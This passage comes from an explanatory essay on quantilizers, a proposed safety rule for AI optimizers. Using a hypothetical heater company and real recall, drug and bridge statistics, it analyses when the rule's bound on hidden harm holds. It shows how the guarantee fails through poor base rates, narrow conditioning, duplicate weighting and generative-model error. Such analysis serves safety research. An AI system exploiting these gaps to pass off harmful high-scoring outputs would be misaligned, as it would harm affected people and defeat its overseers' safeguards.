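$$\frac{0.0001 + 4 \times 0.002}{5} = 0.00162,$$

and the quantilizer's bound from 1% to about 16%. Some of those drafts may be excellent heaters that an engineer dropped because a supplier went out of business. But files of old drafts seldom give the reason for a rejection, so the company can't easily keep these and discard the dangerous ones.

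Filtering by date has drawbacks whichever period is kept. A file of recent heaters leaves out old ones with asbestos insulation, but the faults of recent heaters have had less time to come to light. Safety records also change over time. ChEMBL (2025) reported 327 withdrawn drug forms, 103 more than before, so anyone using the previous release would have missed nearly a third of them. Hunter and colleagues describe an earlier review of the rules that added 38 drugs to the withdrawn list and took 12 off it.

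### Weights

The company must also decide how much weight to give each design. *AutoBrep* (2025) split the files in ABC into about 3.1 million parts and found only about 1.3 million different ones. Keeping one copy of each raises the probability of a part that appears once from 1 in 3.1 million to 1 in 1.3 million. No part's probability rises by more than this factor of 2.4, so removing duplicates can make harm at most 2.4 times as common. Putting the duplicates back could increase harm much more, because a part with 1,000 copies would become about 420 times as probable.

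Whether duplicate designs should count depends on how they arose. If a thousand engineers independently design the same bracket, another engineer with the same brief will probably design it too. But a thousand copies made by beginners following the same tutorial show only that the tutorial is popular.

The distribution of medicines also depends on what is counted. MacInChem's *ChEMBL 37 is out* (2026) lists 2,921,148 compounds but 3,824,604 compound records, because a compound gets a separate record for each source that reports it. Drug labels are distributed even more unevenly. The painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol) has about 5,000 labels in the United States, according to Hunter and colleagues, so a program that drew labels at random would return it about 5,000 times as often as a drug with one label. The study of boxed warnings avoids this by counting each ingredient once.

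A heater company might instead weight designs by units sold, since the best-selling heaters have had the most use and their faults are the most likely to be known. The bound holds for any of these weightings, but only if the company measures the base rate with the same weights it uses for the draw. Suppose its file has 1,000 designs and one of them is hazardous, but the company stopped making that one early, so it accounts for only one in a million heaters sold. If the company uses that figure as the base rate, the bound appears to be 1 in 10,000. But if the program weights all designs equally in the draw, the base rate is 1 in 1,000, and the quantilizer returns the hazardous design one time in ten if it has one of the ten highest scores.

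The base distribution also depends on who contributed the designs. In one of Carey's experiments, with a simulated car between two hills, the experimenter played all 901 demonstrations by hand, so the base distribution described only one person's behavior. A record from a single design office is narrow in a similar way, because its engineers share training, suppliers and blind spots.

### The distribution for this brief

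A heater that is safe in a living room can be lethal beside a bath, so hidden cost depends on the brief as well as the design. $P$ also depends on the brief, because an engineer who is told that the heater is for a bathroom will protect it against water. Conditioning on a brief means using only the probabilities that apply given that brief.

A base rate for all briefs together can hide a high rate for one of them. Suppose a record has a million heaters, of which 100 are hazardous in the room they were designed for:

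| Brief | Designs | Hazardous | Base rate | Bound for $q = 1/100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other rooms | 990,000 | 40 | 1 in 24,750 | 0.4% |
| Bathroom | 10,000 | 60 | 1 in 167 | 60% |
| All | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |

A company that wanted a bathroom heater and relied on the pooled figure would think its risk was at most 1%, when it could be 60%. Conditioning on a brief filters the record, so the formula for filters applies. Bathroom heaters are 1% of this record, so their base rate of harm could be as high as 1 in 100. The bound would then be 1, so it would not limit the risk.

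Drawing from the whole record instead would be even worse, because nearly all the heaters in it are for dry rooms. Most of them would be hazardous in a bathroom, although the record correctly lists them as safe.

ChEMBL's rule for withdrawn drugs has a similar effect. If regulators withdraw a drug only for infants, the database doesn't flag it, because adults can still take it. That is reasonable in a general database, but someone designing a medicine for infants would find no withdrawal flag on a drug that regulators had judged too dangerous for infants. Diethylstilbestrol, one of the 12 drugs that lost the flag, lost it because doctors still use the drug to treat prostate cancer.

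Carey makes the same point about language models. A model that continues a prompt as a person would is, in effect, a quantilizer whose fraction is the chance that a person would write that prompt. For most prompts this chance is tiny, so any guarantee relative to human text as a whole is very weak. Likewise, if a heater brief accounts for 1 in 100,000 designs in a record, a quantilizer with $q = 1/100$ has a ratio cap of 10 million relative to the whole record. The company can use a factor of 100 only if it knows the base rate for its own brief.

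Asking a model to imitate better designers also conditions the distribution. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests prompting the model to write as a good and extremely capable person with a given task, but warns that this raises the odds of a bad outcome. For example, the model might imitate a biologist whose very useful invention also makes engineered pandemics more likely, or someone who merely believes he is good, since he would fit the prompt just as well.

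The more specific the brief, the fewer recorded designs match it. Of the 10,000 bathroom heaters, perhaps 300 mount on a wall, and 12 of those give 1,500 watts and cost less than \$40 to make. If the 12 are a fair sample of what engineers would design for this brief, the company can choose the best of them with a ratio cap of 12, but it has no way to identify the top 1% of such designs. A hazard that affects 1 design in 1,000 would probably not appear among the 12.

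The company will have to borrow designs from similar briefs, or train a generative model that does so implicitly. It should probably borrow from briefs in which the same things make a heater dangerous. For a 1,500-watt bathroom heater, a 1,400-watt bathroom heater is a better guide than any living-room heater, even one with the same power, price and mounting. But choosing briefs this way requires some idea of what the dangers are, which using a quantilizer doesn't otherwise require.

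### Wei Dai's question

Conditioning can also make the base distribution too narrow. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, asked what would happen if the distribution came from a machine learning system that predicted people very well. The system might be nearly certain of what a person would do, which would leave the quantilizer almost nothing to choose from. If the system were less accurate, the spread in its predictions would come more from the learning algorithm than from the person.

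Suppose a system predicts one heater engineer so well that it gives a 99.9% probability to a particular oil-filled design. The other 0.1% is spread over designs that she would never draw, all of which score higher. With $q = 1/100$, the quantilizer keeps all of this 0.1% and fills the remaining 0.9% with the oil-filled heater. It therefore returns that heater 90% of the time and one of the system's mistakes 10% of the time. The bound still holds relative to the system's own distribution, but the harm in that distribution depends on the system's errors rather than the engineer's care. If the system made no mistakes, the quantilizer would always return the oil-filled heater, which the company could have got by asking her for a design.

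Dai considered whether people could help by deliberately choosing at random, but didn't see how they would do it. An engineer who rolls a die to choose among six sketches still can't choose a design that hasn't occurred to her.

The reply was that a person could have made many different plans, and that the one she makes often depends on what she happened to think of rather than on a judgement that the others were bad. The system could therefore vary the starting conditions and predict her choice under each. It might list the options in a different order, make the room slightly warmer, or suppose that she had just thought of some random words. Together, the predictions would form the base distribution. Varying a condition can make the predictions a worse guide to the right choice if that condition matters to the decision, as temperature does for someone deciding whether to wear a jacket.

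For the heater, the system could vary which engineer gets the brief, what she worked on last and which parts catalogue she uses. It shouldn't vary the mains voltage, because a simple heating element designed for 120 volts gives off nearly four times its intended heat on a 230-volt supply. Someone has to decide which conditions are harmless to vary. The base rate of harm is then an average over all of those conditions, including times when the engineer is tired.

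The problem is less serious for a company with a large record, because thousands of engineers with different habits produced the designs. It arises when a system conditions on so much detail that only one engineer on one day matches.

### Giving every possible design the same weight

A uniform distribution over all possible designs, though simpler than one based on human records, gives the most probability to whichever group of designs has the most members. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives the example of a position in the video game Pac-Man with three possible outcomes: a ghost kills the player, or the player survives and reaches either a cherry or an apple. A uniform choice among these outcomes keeps the player alive two times in three, only because there are two kinds of fruit.

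Most possible heater designs are dangerous. A cut-out has to be of the right type, in the right place and correctly wired, and there are many more ways to get each of these wrong than right. If a heater has ten such details with ten possible settings each, and only one setting of each is safe, then 1 combination in 10 billion is safe. The base rate of harm across all combinations is therefore almost 1, and the quantilizer's bound is almost 100, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

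A uniform distribution also depends on the file format. In DeepCAD's format, each extrusion has nine continuous parameters with 256 levels each, so adding one extrusion multiplies the number of possible files by more than $10^{21}$. Nearly all possible files therefore use almost all of the 60 allowed commands, whereas people often draw simple shapes. If the format stored the width of a grille to one more decimal place, there would be ten times as many possible files for heaters with grilles, although nothing about heaters had changed.

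A base distribution of human designs gives nearly all possible arrangements of Earth's atoms a probability of zero. One critic objected to quantilization because even the best 1% of all possible arrangements would be mostly worthless, which is a sound objection to a uniform base but doesn't apply to a base of human designs.

Another proposal weights each option by how little it would change the world, according to some measure of impact. This needs no records or model of people, but the measure would be a second written formula, and it could leave things out just as the score does. For example, it could favor a heater without a cut-out because the heater changes very little until it overheats.

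## How harmful ordinary human designs are, and how well that can be known

The heater company's base rate of 1 in 10,000 is invented. For a real product, someone has to measure $h$, and the bound multiplies any error in that measurement by $1/q$. Ideally, the company would divide the number of hazardous designs of a given kind by the total number of designs of that kind. Public records allow this for medical devices and drugs, because regulators list every approval, and they allow a rough version for bridges.

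### Rates per design

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most medical devices through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) followed the 28,246 devices cleared this way from 2008 to 2017 and found that makers had recalled 10.7% of them at least once by the end of 2019. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices Cleared Through the FDA 510(k)* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) found a similar share, 11.1%, among the 48,376 devices cleared from 2008 to 2023.

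Many recalls concern small faults, such as a laser label that lacked a required danger symbol. Class I recalls are a better measure of $h$, because the FDA uses that class only where there is a reasonable probability of serious injury or death. Dubin and colleagues found class I recalls for 216 of the 28,246 devices, or 0.76%. The figure was 5.2% among 310 high-risk devices, such as implantable pacemakers, which need clinical trials before approval.

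For drugs, the nearest equivalent is withdrawal for safety reasons. *A Comparative Assessment of Approvals and Discontinuations of Systemic Antibiotics* (Rodriguez-Monguio, Seoane-Vazquez and Powers, 2023) counted 38 such withdrawals among the 1,310 new drugs that the FDA approved from 1980 to 2021 (2.9%). In Canada, *How safe are new drugs?* (Lexchin, 2014) reported that 22 of the 528 drugs approved from 1990 to 2009 (4.2%) left the market, mostly for safety reasons. For the European Union, Lexchin cites 16 withdrawals among 289 drugs approved from 1999 to 2009 (5.5%), but *Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications* found 5 among 185 approved from 2001 to 2010 (2.7%). So even with a public list of approvals, estimates of $h$ can differ by a factor of two depending on which drugs and withdrawals someone counts.

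In one regional US record covering 25 years, about 1 bridge in 4,700 failed each year, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 in 6,900 to 1 in 2,700. Engineers design most large bridges individually, so the rate per bridge is roughly the rate per design. The failure rate did not clearly depend on when a bridge was built, so it is reasonable to add up the yearly rates, which gives about a 1.6% chance of failure over 75 years.

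The table multiplies each rate by $1/q$ for three values of $q$. "None" means the result is above 100%, so the bound doesn't limit the risk.

| Designs | Serious harm | Base rate | $q = 1/10$ | $q = 1/100$ | $q = 1/1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) medical devices | Class I recall within 2 to 12 years | 0.76% | 7.6% | 76% | None |
| High-risk medical devices | Class I recall within 2 to 12 years | 5.2% | 52% | None | None |
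| New US drugs | Withdrawal for safety | 2.9% | 29% | None | None |
| US bridges | Failure within 75 years | 1.6% | 16% | None | None |
| The invented heater | Serious fire hazard | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Hardly any of the risks found for real products would be acceptable in a product about to go on sale. A 7.6% chance of a class I recall might be acceptable for a prototype with months of bench tests ahead. A drug developer might accept a 29% chance of a serious safety problem in a molecule entering development, when most candidates fail anyway. Nobody would build a bridge with a 16% chance of failure. For the most important bridges, US design standards require the chance of collapse from a ship collision to be below 1 in 10,000 a year, which is about 0.75% over 75 years.

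To keep the chance of a class I recall to 1%, a device maker would need $q = 0.76$, which discards only the lowest-scoring quarter of human designs. If scores are normally distributed, that gains about 0.4 standard deviations over copying human designs, compared with 2.67 for $q = 1/100$. For drugs and bridges, no value of $q$ would be large enough, because the base rate is already above 1%.

### What the rates mix together

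Some of this harm has little to do with design. *Recall Rates of Total Knee Arthroplasty Devices* gives the most common reasons for orthopaedic recalls from 2015 to 2019 as packaging errors (33%), manufacturing errors (24%) and flawed designs (24%). If flawed designs also accounted for 24% of class I recalls of 510(k) devices, the base rate for design faults would be about 0.18%, and the bound for $q = 1/100$ would be 18% instead of 76%. But a device maker probably shouldn't subtract all the other recalls. Some shapes are harder to manufacture or to pack in a sterile pouch, and if the score doesn't account for this, those shapes will sometimes rank higher.

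The averages also hide large differences between briefs, as with the bathroom heaters. Dubin and colleagues' figures for 510(k) devices include 41 class I recalls among 1,196 anaesthesia devices and 6 among 5,375 orthopaedic devices, so the anaesthesia rate is about 30 times the orthopaedic rate. With $q = 1/10$, the bound is about 34% for an anaesthesia device and 1% for an orthopaedic device.

### Portable heaters

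The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Keep Warm and Safe This Winter* reports that portable heaters were involved in an average of 1,600 fires, 70 deaths and 150 injuries a year from 2020 to 2022. The commission publishes hazard reports by type of product rather than for each design. Estimating the share of heater designs that are hazardous would require knowing how many designs are in use and which of them started the fires.

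The totals are still useful if the company weights designs by the number of heaters in use. The base rate is then the average harm per heater, so the company can scale the totals without knowing how many heaters there are. If draws from a quantilizer replaced every portable heater in the country, the bound would allow up to 700 deaths a year for $q = 1/10$, 7,000 for $q = 1/100$ and 70,000 for $q = 1/1{,}000$. The last two totals would cause a national scandal, and the first probably would too.

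Calculating a rate per heater requires the number of heaters in use. If 40 million portable heaters were in use, a made-up number, 1 in 25,000 would start a fire each year, and 1 in 2,500 would do so over a ten-year life. With $q = 1/100$, the bound on the chance of a fire over those ten years would be 1 in 25.

The harm heaters do depends heavily on how people use them. U.S. Fire Administration's *Portable Heater Fires in Residential Buildings (2017-2019)* (2021) lists placing the heater too close to something that burns as the leading factor, in 48% of cases. At least some of the harm from these fires belongs in $h$, even though the owner made the mistake, because the same mistake is less likely to start a fire when the heater has a steel grille.

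### Harm that appears late

Canada approved synthetic salmon calcitonin, a hormone drug, in July 1992. It left the market in October 2013 because of a link to cancer. For those 21 years, anyone who judged safety by a list of withdrawn drugs would have counted it as safe.

Calcitonin took the longest of Lexchin's 22 drugs to leave the market, and the median time was about three and a half years. Six left within two years of approval and 14 within five. Checking each drug two years after approval would therefore have given a base rate of 1.1% instead of 4.2%. Even 4.2% may be too low, because Lexchin had followed the newest drugs for less than four years.

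Measures that include milder harms also keep rising for a long time. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an estimate that a new drug has a 20% chance of getting a new boxed warning or being withdrawn over 25 years, and that half of new boxed warnings come within the first seven years.

When faults take time to appear, this is especially a problem for a quantilizer if newer designs tend to score higher, because it will then favour the designs whose faults have had the least time to show.

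### Harm that is hard to trace

Harm may also be too rare for anyone to notice. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a safety study of an inhaled painkiller. The researchers planned to follow 1,250 patients and expected about 16 to have liver problems even if the drug caused none. Two extra cases caused by the drug would be hard to detect, because chance alone typically moves such a count by about 4 in either direction. Yet at that rate, the drug would cause 1,600 extra cases in every million patients. The researchers planned comparison groups, including one of 10,000 patients, to help detect such a difference.

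Heater companies rarely have anything similar. CPSC warns that space heaters can also harm people by overheating them, and its staff report *A Preliminary Analysis of Hyperthermia Deaths* examines the resulting deaths. The fire statistics don't cover this harm, which is harder to recognize than fire damage. When an elderly person with a weak heart dies in a hot bedroom, a doctor could easily attribute the death to heart disease.

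Recorded harm also depends on how hard people look for it. According to *Drug safety*, many countries set up agencies to monitor drugs only after the thalidomide disaster of 1961. In Canada, yearly reports of adverse drug reactions rose about ninefold from 1998 to 2011, although the number of prescriptions only doubled. Over roughly the same period, the share of new drugs that eventually left the market stayed close to 4%. Lexchin thinks monitoring may have improved while checks before approval became less strict, but the public data can't settle this. Using the number of reports to measure $h$ would have led to the conclusion that drugs had become several times as dangerous.

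### Designs that disappear without explanation

Of the 1,310 drugs in Rodriguez-Monguio and colleagues' study, 210 had left the US market by the end of 2021, but only 38 count as safety withdrawals. Companies don't have to explain why they stop selling a drug, so the true number of safety withdrawals may be higher. If all 210 drugs had been unsafe, the base rate would be 16% instead of 2.9%.

The true figure is probably much nearer the lower one, because many drugs leave the market for commercial reasons. *US postmarketed drug removals* (Bindel and Seifert, 2026) examined 166 drugs that left the US market between 1955 and 2026. Makers discontinued 88 and the FDA withdrew the other 78. The discontinued drugs include thiopental, whose maker stopped selling it because American prisons used it in executions. But they also include pirprofen and alatrofloxacin, which their makers removed because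 of liver damage, and which a count of FDA withdrawals alone would miss.

Designs that never reached the market are even harder to count. *Drug Development and the Use of Induced Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Cardiomyocytes* reports an analysis of 174 drug projects that failed in the later stages of development from 2013 to 2015 and had a stated reason. Another 44 failed without one. Safety was the reason for 24% of the 174, or about 42 projects. That is more than all the safety withdrawals in the 42 years of US approvals, but the comparison is loose because the analysis counts each use of a drug separately.

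Like the heater engineers' rejected drafts, these failures would raise the base rate if the base distribution included them.

### Safeguards that come after the design

Product records describe designs after testing. Suppose 1 in 100 heater designs is hazardous before testing, and a safety laboratory catches 99 of every 100 hazardous ones. About 1 in 10,000 of the designs that pass is then hazardous, and a study of heaters on sale would find this lower rate. But if the company ranks designs before testing them, the relevant base rate is 1 in 100. With $q = 1/100$, the bound on the probability of choosing a hazardous design is then 1, which every probability satisfies.

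Testing only the chosen design may not be enough. In the worst case, every design in the top hundredth is hazardous. The laboratory rejects 99 out of 100 of them, but a company that keeps drawing until one passes still ends up with a hazardous heater every time. If the company has designs tested first and ranks only those that pass, the base rate is 1 in 10,000 again and the bound is about 1%. This costs far more because the laboratory must examine hundreds of heaters instead of one or a few.

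Some protection comes even later, from smoke alarms. CPSC advises people to put one on every level of the home and in each bedroom. The 70 deaths a year occur in a country where many homes already have alarms, and the same heaters would probably kill more people in homes without them. Home heating fires in the United States have fallen since 2002, and a report quoted by Product Safety Letter attributes part of the decline to standards that require heaters to switch off when they tip over and to have better coil guards. A company that used recent fire statistics but sold its heater where no such standard applied would be relying on a base rate that the standards had helped to lower.

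The failure record for bridges reflects decades of inspection and repair. A crew that knows where cracks form in an ordinary steel girder may not know where to look on an unfamiliar shape, so a new kind of bridge could fail at a higher rate than the recorded 1.6%. It is uncertain how much inspection helps. There is no sign in the regional record that changes in design codes and maintenance rules have much reduced the failure rate. Stanford News' *When bridges collapse* describes research suggesting that current methods of assessing bridges underestimate how vulnerable they are.

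### What a clean record can prove

Suppose the company examines $n$ designs, drawn independently from the base distribution, and finds no serious hazard. If the true share of hazardous designs is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly $-3$. If the true rate were higher than $3/n$, at least one hazard would have turned up more than 95% of the time. Statisticians therefore call $3/n$ the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval, and the calculation is known as the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug regulators require it for side effects that never appeared in trials.

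A record of 3,000 clean designs thus shows, with 95% confidence, that at most 1 design in 1,000 is hazardous. With $q = 1/100$, the bound on the quantilizer's chance of a hazard is 1 in 10. In general, to certify a chance of at most $\varepsilon$, the company needs a clean record of

$$n = \frac{3}{q\,\varepsilon}$$

designs. With $q = 1/100$, a 1% chance takes 30,000 designs, more than the number of 510(k) devices of every kind that the FDA cleared in ten years. A chance of 1 in 10,000 takes three million.

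With fewer than $3/q$ designs, a record of no harm gives no guarantee, because the bound is above 1. For $q = 1/100$, the threshold is 300 designs. The 12 recorded heaters that met the detailed bathroom brief are too few. Even if all 12 were safe, the exact formula would give an upper limit of 22% on the rate of harm, and choosing the best of the 12 could multiply that by 12, which again puts the bound above 1.

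A large enough sample with no hazardous designs is also unlikely unless the designs are considerably safer than the company needs to show. If 1 heater in 10,000 is hazardous, a sample of 30,000 will contain about three hazardous ones on average, with only a 5% chance of containing none. With exactly three, the upper limit is about $7.75/n$, or 1 in 3,900, and the bound for $q = 1/100$ is 2.6%. So even with ideal data, the company couldn't certify the 1% bound that follows from the true rate.

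The upper limit can be far above the true rate when there are few designs. Dhawan and colleagues found no class I recalls among 322 devices for closing wounds. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.93%, nearly three times the 0.34% they found for plastic surgery devices as a whole. A company that expects wound closure devices to be about as safe as other plastic surgery devices could pool the data to get a tighter limit, but it would be relying on a judgement about which devices are alike.

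The formula assumes that every hazard in the sample would be found. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report of zero harm to ask how thoroughly, and for how long, anyone looked. If checks find only a share $d$ of hazardous designs, the upper limit becomes $3/(nd)$. Only 6 of the 22 Canadian withdrawals happened within two years, so $d$ might be about 0.27 for a two-year record. With a clean record of 3,000 designs, the upper limit would then be 1 hazardous design in 270, and the bound for $q = 1/100$ would rise from 10% to 37%.

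Independence is just as doubtful. The 510(k) route encourages companies to base new devices on old ones, and Dhawan and colleagues cite a finding that 97% of the surgical meshes cleared from 2013 to 2015 trace back to six devices from before 1976. Suppose the company's 3,000 heaters fall into 30 families of 100, and heaters in the same family share their faults. The record then has only 30 independent designs, so the upper limit is about 1 in 10, and a quantilizer with $q = 1/100$ has no useful bound.

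### When a few designs do most of the harm

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the fraction of designs that are hazardous, but $h$ is the average harm per design, and a design too rare to appear in the sample can account for most of it. Suppose 1 heater design in 10,000 burns down one house, and 1 in 10 million has a timer fault that makes every unit overheat on the same winter night and burns down 10,000 houses. The common hazard adds 0.0001 houses per design to $h$ and the timer fault adds 0.001, so $h$ is 0.0011. About 91% of that comes from the timer fault, which a sample of 3,000 designs has a 99.97% chance of missing. With $q = 1/100$, the bound is 0.11 houses, instead of the 0.01 that the company would calculate from the common hazard alone.

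Real recalls are very uneven in size too. Dhawan and colleagues list seven recalls as examples, ranging from 2 units of a laser to 4,026,287 units of a tissue expander, a temporary implant that stretches the skin. The expander, whose textured surface was linked to a rare lymphoma, accounts for 92% of the units in the seven recalls but is only one of the 3,194 plastic surgery devices in their study. A random sample of 300 of those devices would have a 91% chance of leaving it out. The number of units overstates the harm, since most people with the implant never got the disease, but it shows how much an estimate of harm can depend on one design.

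Popular designs often do the most damage when they go wrong. Rofecoxib, an anti-inflammatory drug, was the tenth most prescribed medicine in Canada in 2003, and it left the market the next year because of heart problems. A count of withdrawn drugs gives it the same weight as remoxipride, an antipsychotic that was sold for less than eight months. If hidden cost means the total harm to the patients who take a drug, the two drugs should have very different values of $c$.

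No sample can rule out a harm that is rare enough and large enough. If the company knows that no design can do more than $m$ units of harm, a clean record of $n$ designs gives $h \le 3m/n$, and the company can lower $m$ by starting small. For example, a first run of 1,000 heaters in 1,000 separate houses can directly burn down only those houses and perhaps some neighbouring ones. A clean record of 3,000 designs would then limit $h$ to about one house per run, and the quantilizer's expected harm to about 100 houses. That is still a terrible guarantee, but it is finite, and the company can see how the heaters perform in their first winter before it builds a million more.

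### The argument from accepted risk

Someone could reply that the company doesn't need to know $h$, because the bound is relative and people already live with the fires that ordinary heaters cause.

A known multiple can help with a decision even when $h$ is uncertain. Suppose 1 in every 100 portable heaters in the United States came from the quantilizer, and the base distribution weights designs by the number in use. Expected deaths could rise from 70 a year to at most about 139 with $q = 1/100$, and to at most about 76 with $q = 1/10$. If the official count had missed half of the deaths, all these numbers would double, but the percentage increases would stay the same. A regulator could reasonably allow a trial that would raise expected deaths by at most 9%, but refuse one that could raise them by 99%.

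Such multiples already occur among human designs. Dubin and colleagues estimate that, at any given time after approval, high-risk devices are about 7.3 times as likely as 510(k) devices to have a first class I recall. Doctors still implant these high-risk devices. Of the 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved early under its accelerated programme from 2011 to 2020, 36 later needed some safety action and 2 left the market for safety reasons, according to *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*. Patients and doctors accept these risks because the alternative may be heart failure or an untreated tumour.

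But people who accept $h$ need not accept $h/q$. Suppose people keep buying ordinary heaters because the benefit of each one, $v$, is greater than its expected harm. This implies only that $h < v$, so the quantilizer's expected harm is below $v/q$. With $q = 1/100$, that harm could be nearly 100 times the benefit of an ordinary heater. To conclude that the quantilizer's heater is worth having, the company must show that $h$ is far smaller than $v$, which requires at least a rough measurement of $h$.

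People also can't knowingly accept a harm that nobody has discovered. A Canadian patient who took calcitonin in 1995 may have accepted the side effects on the label, but the label didn't list the cancer risk. An unrecognized danger that is small in today's heaters could become serious at up to 100 times its ordinary level. The buyer of a quantilized heater gets more heat per dollar in return, which is a much weaker reason to accept extra risk than a failing heart.

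## What the bound becomes when a generative model stands in for the record

All these multiples assume that the program draws from the designs people actually produce. A heater company with 12 recorded designs for its brief can't do that, so it would probably train a generative model on a larger record and draw from the model. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* treats this as the natural way to get a base distribution, since nobody knows how to write one down. But a model never reproduces its record perfectly, and when MIRI announced the rule, it warned that a quantilizer depends strongly on how the base is specified.

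Let $\hat P$ be the model distribution, the one the model samples from. To isolate the model's error, we assume that the record represents $P$ perfectly.

### The error in the proof

The program now ranks the model's designs and keeps the top fraction $q$ of them. Its probabilities $\hat Q(x)$ satisfy $\hat Q(x) \le \hat P(x)/q$, and the rest of the proof goes through as before:

$$\sum_x \hat Q(x)\,c(x) \le \frac{\hat h}{q}, \qquad \hat h = \sum_x \hat P(x)\,c(x).$$

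The quantilizer's expected harm is at most $1/q$ times $\hat h$, the average harm of the model's designs. Recalls and fire statistics come from heaters that people designed and used, so they are evidence about $h$, the average harm of human designs, but only indirect evidence about $\hat h$, because nobody has built the model's heaters.

To get from $h$ to $\hat h$, the company needs to know how far apart the two distributions are. Let $e$ be the total variation distance between them, and let $C$ be the largest hidden cost that any design can have. The two distributions differ most on the set of designs that the model produces more often than people do, so the excess probability on that set is exactly $e$. Then

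$$\hat h - h = \sum_x \big(\hat P(x)-P(x)\big)c(x) \;\le \sum_{x:\,\hat P(x)>P(x)} \big(\hat P(x)-P(x)\big)c(x) \;\le\; eC.$$

The first inequality drops the designs that the model produces too rarely, whose terms are zero or negative. The second replaces every remaining hidden cost with $C$. Dividing by $q$ gives

$$\sum_x \hat Q(x)\,c(x) \le \frac{h + eC}{q}.$$

For the heater, $C = 1$. Suppose $e = 0.01$, so the model gets the probability of every set of designs right to within one percentage point. The bound is then $(0.0001 + 0.01)/0.01 = 1.01$, which is greater than 1 and so rules nothing out.

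The formula's caution is justified. If the model produced slightly fewer wire coils than people do and made up the difference with heaters that have no cut-out, those heaters would be 1.01% of its output. They have the highest score, so they would fill the whole top hundredth.

| Distance $e$ | Limit on the model's average harm | Bound for $q = 1/100$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00011 | 1.1% |
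| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0002 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0011 | 11% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.0101 | None |

The model's error therefore has to be small compared with $h/C$. An error of 1 in 1,000 would be excellent for most purposes, but it is ten times the heater's base rate, so it makes the bound eleven times as large.

This loosens the bound most, proportionally, for the safest kinds of product. If only one human heater design in a million were hazardous, an exact base would give a limit of 0.01%. A model with $e$ = 1/10,000 would give 1.01%, about a hundred times as much, so the guarantee would reflect almost none of the engineers' care. For medical devices cleared through the 510(k) route, where 0.76% have a class I recall, the same error would only raise the bound from 7.6% to 7.7% at $q = 1/10$.

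### When hidden cost has no limit

The formula treats every error as if it led to the worst possible design. Suppose an ordinary hazardous heater burns down one home, but the worst conceivable heater could burn down a block of 200 flats. With $e = 1/10{,}000$ and $q = 1/100$, the bound rises from 0.01 homes to 2.01, even if no human-designed heater has ever burned down a whole block.

If hidden cost has no upper limit, its expected value has no finite bound. Suppose that once in a billion draws the model produces a particular heater that no engineer would ever design. Its harm doesn't count towards $h$, but the quantilizer could return it once in ten million draws. If it did a trillion units of harm, it would add 100,000 to the expected hidden cost, and nothing in the record rules out a trillion or any larger number. Carey proves the same for any rule that can return a design outside the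 support of $P$.

When the base distribution is exact, the quantilizer guarantee requires only that the average hidden cost be finite. If a learned model replaces that distribution, each action's hidden cost must also have an upper limit, unless the company knows something more about the model than its total variation distance from the exact distribution. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* objected that the guarantee disappears without such a limit, and the post's author agreed and doubted that useful limits exist, but the objection is mistaken when the base distribution is exact.

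### A condition that preserves the bound

Suppose the company knew that the model never gives any design more than $1 + d$ times its true probability. Then

$$\hat Q(x) \le \frac{\hat P(x)}{q} \le \frac{(1+d)\,P(x)}{q},$$

and multiplying by $c(x)$ and adding up gives

$$\sum_x \hat Q(x)\,c(x) \le \frac{(1+d)\,h}{q}.$$

With $d = 0.5$, the limit for the heater is 1.5%. The bound doesn't include the largest possible hidden cost $C$, so it holds however bad the worst design is, provided $h$ is finite. The condition also keeps the model inside the support of $P$, since a design with probability zero under $P$ has a limit of $(1 + d) \cdot 0 = 0$.

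Leaving out human designs weakens this bound surprisingly little. Suppose the model never learned to produce wire coils, which are half of all human designs, but gets the proportions of everything else right. Its distribution is then the human record with the coils removed. Every other design becomes twice as probable, so $d = 1$ and the limit is 2%. The total variation distance is 0.5, for which the earlier formula gives a useless bound of about 50.

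The company couldn't relax the condition much without knowing which designs are harmful, because all the hidden harm in human practice might come from a single high-scoring design for which the model exceeded the limit.

*Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* describes a family of rules that trade score against distance from a base, with the quantilizer at one extreme. It also considers using a learned estimate of human behaviour as the base. If distance is the logarithm of the largest probability ratio, as it is for the quantilizer, the bounds on distance can be added. The quantilizer is at most $\log(1/q)$ from the model, and the model is at most $\log(1+d)$ from human practice, so the quantilizer is at most the sum of these from human practice. That sum is the logarithm of the new cap.

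### Why ordinary training doesn't meet the condition

Developers usually train generative models by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting the model until it gives the recorded designs as high a probability as possible. With enough data, this amounts to minimizing the KL divergence from the record to the model:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|\hat P) = \sum_x P(x)\log P(x) - \sum_x P(x)\log \hat P(x).$$

The first sum doesn't depend on the model. The second is the average log-probability that the model gives to a human design, and training raises it.

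Because the average is taken over human designs, it penalizes the two kinds of mistake very differently. *CoT* (2018) points out that as the model's probability for a design people do produce approaches zero, its log-probability falls toward negative infinity and the penalty grows without limit. But a spurious design, meaning one that people never produce, has $P(x) = 0$ and contributes nothing to either sum, however often the model returns it. Spurious designs are penalized only indirectly, because probabilities add up to 1 and any probability the model gives to them is taken from human designs.

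That penalty is easy to work out. If a share $e$ of the model's output is spurious and the rest has the right proportions, then $\hat P(x) = (1-e)P(x)$ for every human design, and

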